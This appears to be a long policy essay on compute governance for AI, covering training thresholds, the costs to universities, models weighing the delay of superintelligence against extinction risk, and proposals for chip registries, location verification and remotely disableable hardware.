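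Existing thresholds for general-purpose models therefore do not affect ordinary academic work. Texas would have to use all the chips it bought to train a single model for 16 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and for 13 years to reach California's 10^26. Only a national machine like the Swiss one could reach either threshold in a reasonable time. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, which Princeton's chips could reach in about ten days.

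*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a university would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing before training began, and the run could use only methods from an approved list. The treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain an existing model.

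A separate hardware rule would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility, on a register that governments update every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are under the same owners, but a small cluster might have to move to a bigger facility, and its owner would then use it remotely. The rule would not apply to the typical academic with four A100s, but it would cover the clusters at Princeton, Harvard and Texas.

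### Why the proposed limits are so low

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low, because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below what developers used for strong models in 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms.

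The hardware limit is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Under favourable conditions (lower numerical precision and 50% of peak speed), 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do a small run but would struggle to complete a banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. An even lower limit would be hard to enforce, because clusters become difficult to find below about 100 chips.

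The threshold of 16 protects hobbyists and consumers well, but a university department can easily own more. Whether the burden on universities is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or expects it only from much larger models, would see little benefit in inspecting a university's month-long training run.

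The proposal's restrictions on research would affect more academics than its limits on compute would. The restrictions cover research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need, whatever hardware the researcher has. Countries would have to ban publishing or teaching the prohibited part of this research. In Hao and colleagues' study, 47% of the papers mainly developed algorithms. Many of these make small improvements or serve a narrow purpose, so the ban would not cover all of them, but their researchers would need an official to tell them which work is banned.

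Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they fear that without restrictions, algorithmic progress would force regulators to monitor ever smaller machines. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in two years four A100s will need less than a month to match a training run that takes 10^22 FLOP today. Regulators would then have to monitor the typical academic, and eventually home computers.

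The effects on safety research are mixed. An open model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits in the combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. A safety group could therefore run it on unregistered hardware. Retraining it on a billion tokens takes only about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level that requires approval. But updating all the parameters at once means storing several more numbers for each one, which would normally require a larger, monitored cluster.

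### Scarcer and more expensive chips

A policy can also affect universities without applying to them. In an invented example, manufacturers sell 100 units of chips a year, 98 to companies and two to universities, and a government halves production. Companies buy about 5% less for every 10% rise in price. Universities have a fixed sum from grants, so they buy half as much if the price doubles. The price has to rise almost fourfold for demand to fall to the new level of production. Companies end up with about half as many chips as before, and universities with about a quarter.

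The direction of the result would be the same whenever companies can raise their budgets and universities can't. This strengthens the case for reserving part of a limited supply of compute for research, rather than giving universities money to compete for it.

Export controls may at first make chips cheaper for universities in the United States and Europe, because chips that manufacturers cannot sell to China become available to other buyers. This would last until manufacturers cut production. A cap on training would probably have little effect on chip prices, because companies could use the chips to run models for customers instead.

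Rules that push academics from their own machines to commercial clouds would be expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000 to own, while reserving one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. The treaty avoids most of this problem by letting owners retain ownership of chips that have been moved elsewhere.

### The burden of paperwork

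Companies can spread the cost of licences and registration over thousands of chips, and they employ staff to do the paperwork. At a university without such staff, professors and students do it themselves. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project lasted 123 days, so a two-week wait for approval would take up 11% of a project that long and might make a student miss a conference deadline.

These researchers already spend a lot of time applying for money. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of academic computing, accepted 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26%. Researchers now have to submit more than five proposals on average to win one grant, up from about four.

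Identity checks on cloud customers would directly affect few academics, because few have a cloud budget. More would be affected if public programmes supplied compute through commercial clouds. A programme could then check its researchers once and vouch for them to each cloud company.

Rules on sharing knowledge could disrupt research more than rules on chips would. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export and require a licence. If the government applied this rule to AI training methods, as Scher and colleagues suggest it could, a professor might need a licence to discuss their own research with their foreign doctoral students.

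### What export controls have done to researchers

There is little direct evidence about how export controls affect academics. Research on the controls, such as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), mostly studies companies like DeepSeek. Khandelwal and colleagues quote a researcher in Oman who found GPUs hard to get in the Middle East, but one comment isn't enough to tell how much of the difficulty was due to export licences rather than price or a general shortage.

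The controls may affect Chinese academics less than Chinese companies, because they aim mainly at data-centre chips and many academics use slower desktop or workstation cards. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations had trained a notable share of the large models developed outside industry, with generous government support for some laboratories. China and the United States also led in published research on foundation models between 2022 and 2024. None of this shows what Chinese researchers would have done with better chips. A shortage would probably first stop the large training experiments that few academics anywhere can afford.

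A better study would compare research groups that depended on restricted chips with similar groups that did not, before and after October 2022. But papers rarely give the necessary details. Hao and colleagues found that about 17% of papers stated how many GPUs they used and 24% stated which type. When they asked authors whose papers gave a GPU count, 46% said they had used more than the paper reported. If conferences required authors to disclose their hardware, governments could find out much more easily whether a compute policy was harming research.

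### Exempting research

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. This protects a university's experiments regardless of their size. But a dangerous model is no safer in a university, and a company could avoid the rules by moving a project to a cooperative institution. One academic machine has 10,000 chips, so an exemption based only on the type of institution would leave a significant gap in a strict compute cap.

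An exemption based on size is easier to check than one based on purpose, though less flexible, and it works as long as regulators keep the limit well above what ordinary academic work needs. The treaty would let its technical body approve safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto such a decision. Safety researchers would depend on officials who may not recognise a promising idea, and on two governments that could use approvals as leverage in other disputes.

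For a reporting law, a simple size threshold is probably enough, since missing an academic project would do little harm. A strict cap also needs some exemption by purpose, with a short deadline for decisions. Otherwise the cap could block the research it is meant to allow time for.

### Public compute

Governments can also supply compute themselves. The United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Allen and Taufer count about 900 research teams and educators that it supported in its first two and a half years. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that more than 25 companies have contributed. Senators reintroduced a bill this year to make the programme permanent.

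In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center. That award and funding for a related data-sharing platform total nearly $60 million, according to *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026). NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs.

Most of this money is for services and staff rather than chips. The centre will run the national portal, connect existing computers and train users, while NSF's money for the hubs goes to coordination, staff and teaching. States, universities and companies are supposed to contribute the hardware. At 2025 prices, the whole $35 million would buy about 1,100 H100s, which is 0.3% of Meta's order and about a ninth of the number in the Swiss universities' machine. Britain has its own AI Research Resource, which Besiroglu and colleagues describe as partly a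 response to worries about competitiveness and talent.

Shared computers also tend to help universities that are already strong. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of the national computing resources open to academics and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Smaller institutions may lack the staff to apply or may not know these resources exist. ACCESS, an NSF programme whose current funding ends in 2027, allocates time on these machines. It approves small requests quickly and reserves full review for large ones, which helps newcomers get started.

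### Whether subsidies also speed up AI

Giving academics compute can also speed up the progress that other policies are trying to slow. Academics might discover better training methods, which companies could then apply at a much larger scale. About half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, so even modest grants could have this effect. Universities also train many of the people AI companies later hire.

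How serious this is depends on whether the government also caps companies' compute. While companies have hundreds of thousands of chips and no cap, research on a public cluster of 1,100 chips probably adds little to what they would discover themselves. Under a strict cap, publicly funded laboratories could become an important source of new methods, and open-ended grants would partly undo the cap.

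Besiroglu and colleagues recommend directing public compute to work that companies are likely to neglect. Their examples include interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), security, and models for neglected diseases. This work cannot be fully separated from capabilities research, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. But a programme can prioritise small controlled experiments and tests of existing models, and require closer review of projects that aim to make training more efficient.

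A small reserve would support many such experiments. If a fifth of those 1,100 chips were set aside for safety research, they could train a model the size of Pythia-1B about 2,500 times a year, based on Khandelwal and colleagues' measurement that four H100s can train Pythia-1B in eight days. A single run of 10^25 FLOP would take the same reserve three and a half years.

However, small experiments cannot answer every question about frontier models. For the remaining questions, Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers controlled access to the models, with protection for trade secrets, and that independent auditors check safety claims. This requires few chips outside the companies. But if access is voluntary, companies can turn away their critics, so a law would have to specify who qualifies and allow researchers to publish what they find.

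## What is lost when beneficial progress is delayed

A compute limit harms other people as well as researchers. If it slows AI as intended, new treatments, scientific results and higher incomes also arrive later, and some people die before a treatment that could have saved them becomes available. Whether a delay is worth these harms depends on how much it reduces the danger from AI.

### A test for delay

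A delay is worth it if

Δp × S > B.

Here Δp is how much the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe, S is what a catastrophe would destroy, and B is the benefits lost during the delay. S and B have to be in the same unit, such as lives.

The number of people who die during a delay is an upper limit on the lives lost because of it. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. The exact figure is slightly lower, because AI would have saved the people who die during the delay only if it did not cause a catastrophe. If a 20% risk remains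 after the delay, the break-even cut is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 points.

Other assumptions lower the figure:

| Assumption | Cut in risk at which a one-year delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths, and only people alive today count | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and ten future people count for each person alive today | 0.07 points |
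| AI would give each person about to die ten more years, and a catastrophe would cost the average person 40 | 0.19 points |

The last row counts remaining years of life instead of lives. Most people who die in a given year are old, so a cure for one disease may give them only a few more years. If AI stopped ageing altogether, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the answer would return to 0.75 points.

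In the third row, future people lose their lives in a catastrophe but lose nothing from a short delay. The more of them there are, the smaller the cut in AI risk that justifies waiting. But the cut must still offset the other dangers humanity faces during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against these dangers. If pandemics and wars had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and safe AI would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, however many future people counted.

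In this test, "delay" means how much later AI's benefits arrive, which can be less than the length of the policy. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, developers would keep 41% of their usual progress during a compute freeze, so a two-year freeze would delay the benefits by about 1.2 years. Under the assumptions in the first row, that freeze breaks even at about 0.9 points.

Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the risk from AI, so whether a delay passes the test depends mostly on how large someone thinks the risk is. In Gan's scenario, where the risk is 75%, an early 12-month pause removes 4.7 points without any safety research, more than six times the highest figure in the table. For someone who puts the total risk at 2%, a year's delay would have to remove more than a third of it to pass the test. A badly designed delay could also increase the risk. Bostrom gives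 the example of a pause that exempts national security, which could push AI work from companies into the military, which is less transparent.

### The best time for superintelligence

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence went well, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once then gives more expected years of life than never launching it if

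(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, so they don't show whether waiting a year is worthwhile. Bostrom uses a second model for that question, in which safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table gives the best waiting time under this model.

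| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk 10% a year | Research cuts the risk 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

An early launch is often better when safety research is very slow, since waiting achieves little, while very fast research favours a short wait because the risk soon becomes small. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens some of the delays. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year raises the delay Bostrom calculates from eight months to 2.6 years.

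The results also depend heavily on how soon people would otherwise die. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual death rate. Most people alive today are young enough that they would die later than this rate implies. With a constant death rate of 0.75%, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years in the same example, instead of eight months. Eleven years is too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But given his other assumptions, eight months is too short, because few people would die in the first years of waiting.

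Bostrom then allows the pace of safety research to vary over time. Once developers have a system that is nearly ready, researchers can test it and use it in their work, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the following months. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. On this view, a compute cap that binds years earlier delays AI when the extra time is least useful for safety. Bostrom adds that chip export restrictions and taxes on data centres probably slow AI a little. Governments should count that effect even if they adopt the measures for other reasons.

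He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. On his assumptions, people alive today would then have 40 years left instead of 1,400, a loss of 97%. Each percentage point of probability that a pause never ends could therefore cancel almost a full percentage point of risk reduction, more than a one-year delay does in the first table. This danger matters less to someone who cares mainly about future generations, who would still be born under a ban.

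All of this leaves out the interests of future people. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that once those people count, very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads the new paper as mostly an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the calculation in favour of acceleration, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. In a reply there, someone defends working out one ethical view at a time, since that view may be part of a more plausible whole. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

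### Income against the risk of extinction

Besides causing deaths, a delay postpones economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A year of AI-driven growth that permanently raised consumption by 10% would then be worth an extinction risk of up to 10% ÷ 6, or 1.7%. The loss from a one-year delay is that large only if people stay a year behind forever. If growth later levels off, they eventually catch up.

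The answer changes as people get richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable compared with staying alive. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly this happens. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2 or more, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If γ is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice is not to use the AI at all, for either value of γ.

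His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people first use the AI. Growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, and in some cases the annual death rate also falls from 1% to 0.5%. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Faster growth | Unlimited consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
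| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do. So for a government that accepts those values of γ, delaying AI-designed medicines would be a much greater loss than delaying an equally profitable entertainment service.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

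The 91% figure is easy to misuse because it comes from a model in which people must take the risk now or never have the AI. If they could have it ten years later, nearly all future generations would still enjoy the longer lives, and the only losses would be those people suffer during the wait. Jones leaves safety research and delay out of his calculations, and says it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting a code error in 2025, reported that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

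Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. In Jones's model with γ at 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at 3.7 times their own consumption, compared with six times for the average American. A permanent 10% rise in consumption is worth a 2.7% risk to them. Bostrom similarly concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. A delay that suits a healthy person in a rich country can therefore be worse for people in these groups.

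### Slow adoption as a way of learning

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, so the harm in those sectors continues.

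In the model's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. The best plan in the model is to start using the technology in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add the others as confidence grows.

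If the new technology grows 2.6% a year and the old one 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60. The better technology should be adopted more slowly because the harm from misuse grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. These results depend on the harm being large, which in this example means one to five times a sector's output. If the harm is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

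The main weakness of this case for delay is its assumption that people learn about the technology at the same speed however few of them use it. If problems appear only when the technology is used, people will learn little by waiting and more by trying it in a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulators can prevent misuse directly.

Acemoglu and Lensman's results favour limits on particular uses over general limits on compute. They show that imposing the same tax in every sector can delay adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. A general chip shortage has much the same effect, because it raises the price for hospitals and propagandists alike. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments can do better by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low, and leaving the others free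 to use it.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute in the United States, thinks governments should not make developers wait for proof of safety. He favors "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as leaving people free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. His main cautionary example is nuclear power, which he thinks was regulated "out of existence" because of excessive caution, according to the institute's *Weekend Interview*.

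In testimony to Congress, Thierer said that European rules and American state laws would together keep citizens from benefiting from AI and help China catch up. He has also warned of a "war on computation", in which governments take real control over computing and science to prevent a hypothetical danger. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his view that enforcing licences for frontier training would require "Orwellian" surveillance, and that China would probably not follow the same rules.

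Part of this case is hard to dispute. People rarely notice a medicine that nobody developed, so governments may give too little weight to B in the inequality. Rules can also fail to reduce the danger. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate effectively, even compared with earlier technologies when they were new.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, however, a company that adopts a technology keeps the profit but bears only part of the damage if things go wrong, so it adopts too early. Laws against specific abuses correct this if the harm is reversible and courts can make the company pay for it, but they do little about harm that is irreversible or larger than any company could pay for. The nuclear example shows that caution can lead to large losses, but we can't infer from it how large the risk from AI is.

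Thierer's objections also apply more to some compute rules than to others. California's SB 53 does not limit compute, so it should delay few benefits. Enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP requires monitoring a few very large sites, while MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s would reach university departments. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, and reviewing them regularly.

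### Which compute limits cost the most

Limits on inference or on the supply of chips reduce the benefits of AI immediately, because every use of a finished model needs compute. The customers who can pay least lose access first, though their uses are not always the least valuable. For example, a clinic in a poor country may have to give up a diagnostic tool while an advertising company keeps its chatbot.

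A cap on the largest training runs leaves existing models running, and developers can use the chips it frees to serve customers. The losses begin when a better model would otherwise have arrived. In an invented example, AI services are worth 100 in the first year and would grow 40% a year without limits. A chip limit removes 30% of their value every year. A training cap removes nothing at first, but growth slows to 20% a year because it comes only from people finding more uses for existing models.

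| Total loss after | Chip limit | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 0 |
| 3 years | 131 | 72 |
| 5 years | 328 | 350 |

The training cap loses fewer of AI's benefits than the alternative policy for the first few years, but more after that. So a government that expects to need only a short delay has good reason to choose the cap, provided it lifts the cap gradually enough to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities from compute that accumulated during the delay.

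A training cap also doesn't restrict small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, including any that could help someone design a pathogen. AlphaFold 2 took 10^20 FLOP to train, and a model that took a hundred times as much would still use only a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

The value of this exemption depends on where the benefits of AI come from. If most new treatments come from specialised models, a training cap delays few of them. But the enormous gains in Bostrom's model come from superintelligence, and a cap tight enough to delay superintelligence would delay those gains too. Bostrom also points out that new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach people around the world. If AI already proposes more drugs than doctors can test, delaying better models by a year may delay new treatments by much less than a year.

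### Limits on linking chips

A government could also leave the number of chips alone and restrict how many can exchange data at full speed, using the hardware limits that Sastry and colleagues describe. A group of 256 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^20 FLOP in about 16 minutes but would need 31 years for 10^26. It could still run several copies of a leading model, so a company with thousands of such groups could serve as many customers as before.

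The limit would probably have several side effects. Some scientific simulations need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so they would slow down along with frontier training unless officials approved larger groups. Operators could no longer freely rearrange their clusters, replace broken chips or resell part of a group, which would raise costs even for small users. Developers would also have a strong reason to find training methods that need less communication between chips. If they succeeded, the limit would lose its effect, and training would be easier to spread over many small sites that inspectors might miss.

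The limit would also miss some dangers, because it would not apply to chips that companies already own and would not stop large numbers of AI agents from running in separate groups. It suits a government that worries mainly about the next generation of models and wants to keep today's services cheap.

### Expected losses in South-east Asia

Compute rules, such as the American rule of November 2026 on chips and rented compute, can harm countries that had no part in making them. Most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most from the American rule, because it has gained the most from South-east Asia's boom in data centres, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. Singapore, which has more than 70 data centres with an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, is also exposed. Its government said it was studying the rule and talking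 to affected companies.

Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expects slower AI-related investment into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while investors wait to see how licensing will work. With fewer Chinese customers, companies also have less reason to expand. But demand from local businesses and governments should support other data centre investment.

These are forecasts made within days of the rule, and The Straits Times gives no total for the expected losses. Analysts had expected global AI exports to cool in 2027 anyway, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown the rule caused. A data centre that a company builds in another country instead of Malaysia is a loss to Malaysia but not necessarily to the world.

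US restrictions on Chinese open models could raise the cost of adopting AI worldwide, because businesses in many countries, including the United States, use these models for their low price. Charu Chanana of Saxo, a Danish investment bank, says Chinese developers fear that such restrictions will come next. Leah Fahy of the consultancy Capital Economics says China might also retaliate by tightening its export controls on critical minerals.

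## Whether to build the means of control before they are needed

A compute limit would sacrifice some benefits, which is a reason to wait for better evidence of danger before imposing one. But a government that waits may be unable to act when the evidence arrives, because it may not know where the chips are or have any way to check a rival's promise to stop using them. Chip registries, location checks and inspection methods can take years to build, so many advocates of compute governance want governments to build them now and decide later whether to use them. Opponents think that having these tools is dangerous, whatever today's government intends to do with them.

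### When building early pays

An option is the ability to act later without being obliged to. It is valuable when a government will learn something useful in the meantime and could not otherwise act on it.

In a hypothetical example, a government chooses a policy in 2027 and learns in 2030 whether a new generation of AI is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody limits it, the loss is 100. A limit would forgo benefits worth 20. To impose one in 2030, the government needs a registry and inspections, which cost 5 to build. It could instead put a quota on chip production, which requires no new means of control. But a quota works slowly, so it would have to begin in 2027, before anyone knows whether it is necessary.

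| Choice in 2027 | Loss if the AI is safe | Loss if it is dangerous | Expected loss at a 30% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, when the means take three years to build | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Wait, when the means take a few months to build | 0 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Build the means now | 5 | 25 | 11 |
| Start a production quota now | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the means take three years to build, building them in 2027 is the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 6% and 75%. Below that range, the danger is too unlikely to justify the cost. Above it, the government should start the quota at once. If the means take only a few months to build, waiting is better than building early unless the danger is certain, because the government then pays for the means only if it needs them.

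Some means of control can be put in place quickly. The Institute for Progress thinks the United States may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks.

A chip registry takes time to build up coverage. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and a registry recorded only chips sold after it opened, it would cover half the stock after one year and 88% after three. A registry that opened during an emergency would therefore miss most of the chips.

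Technical methods for checking what another country does with its chips will probably take the longest to develop. The Institute for Progress cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people in the world working on them. Without these methods, an international agreement would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They write that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They believe that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure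 not to slow down alone.

Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the signatories' request and stresses that they are asking for preparation for later coordination, not for a pause or any other change in the pace of development now. Fortune called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and many different policies would fit it.

The signatories also disagree about what should follow, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants the companies to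 design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

The Institute for Progress makes the request more specific. Officials would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute to serving customers or to safety research. The institute also wants a consortium of government and industry to develop ways of verifying agreements. The consortium would set up test hardware, offer prizes and build a data centre whose owner can prove what the chips are doing. An ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, much less than a frontier data centre.

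### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry lists who holds each advanced chip and where it is. Location checks show whether the list is still correct. In one method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the secret code that identifies it.

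The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still have to vote on the package, but the act will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

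Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the act that may differ from the final text, shows how slowly the system could take shape. The Commerce Department would have a year to require checks, which could be audits at the buyer's site, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or timed signals. It would have two years to assess stronger methods and up to two more to require them. The department could keep a record of every chip's location and user, but would not have to. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there could fall outside it.

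In the forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that four years is too long. The 2025 version gave officials only 180 days to require the first checks. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits might not be unannounced, which would let owners move smuggled chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman argues that the record of chips should be compulsory because governments could later use it to verify a treaty.

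How much time the act needs depends partly on whether the technology exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not put this in writing. But Eastland reports that in December the company said it would require foreign firms that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location for US government audits.

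That announcement makes the industry's objection hard to defend, but it also weakens the case for urgency. If software can locate chips already in use, that part of the system belongs in the "few months" row of the table. Software that works for cooperative owners may still fail against smugglers who tamper with it, and stronger protection takes longer. Acting early would cost the government little. Congress's budget office, CBO (2026), expects the government to need ten more employees and $12 million between 2026 and 2031 to carry out the act, not counting costs to chipmakers or their customers.

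### Remote disabling and shared control

Officials can use registries and location checks to find out where chips are. Other proposals would let someone stop the chips from working. In one design that Sastry and colleagues discuss, a small processor on each AI chip stores a digital licence that the regulator periodically renews. If the licence expires or is invalid, the chip slows down or stops. The regulator could change the conditions of use through software updates, without seizing any hardware.

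Another design would let chips start a very large run only after several parties had all approved it with cryptographic signatures. The parties could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Governments protect some nuclear weapons in a similar way, with locks that no one person can open. Sastry and colleagues consider both designs speculative and suitable, if at all, only for extreme risks.

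Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine such mechanisms into a "Compute Pause Button". They want governments to be able to stop all training above a chosen amount of compute, anywhere in the world. Their plan has three parts:

- Chips would enforce limits on operations, on the number of chips that can work together, and on where models can run.
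- Governments would trace chips and key materials from the factory to the user, and sellers would check who their customers are.
- Export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips are available and who can buy them.

They compare the system to taxation. Lawmakers set the rules, employers withhold tax before workers are paid, and auditors later look for evasion. In the same way, a licensing requirement could block a banned run before it starts, and inspectors could look for banned runs that went ahead anyway. An expert panel would lower the limit when newer models could match older ones using less compute.

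Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that several of the mechanisms are not ready, especially those that change the hardware, and they do not assume governments will agree to use them. The plan is therefore a list of things to develop over several years, and a government could not use it to respond to an emergency in 2027.

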